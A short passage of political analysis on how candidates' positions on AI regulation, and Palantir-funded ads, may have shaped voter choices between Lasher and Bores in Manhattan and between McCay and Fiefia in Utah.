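Lasher's support for AI regulation may matter most. McCay opposed Fiefia's bill, so Utah Republicans who wanted rules for AI had an obvious reason to choose Fiefia, while Manhattan Democrats who wanted them could vote for either of the two leading candidates. That would have made it easier for the Palantir ads to move such voters from Bores to Lasher. Lasher's position also gave voters who resented the AI industry an alternative to Bores, especially if they disliked the money on both sides.
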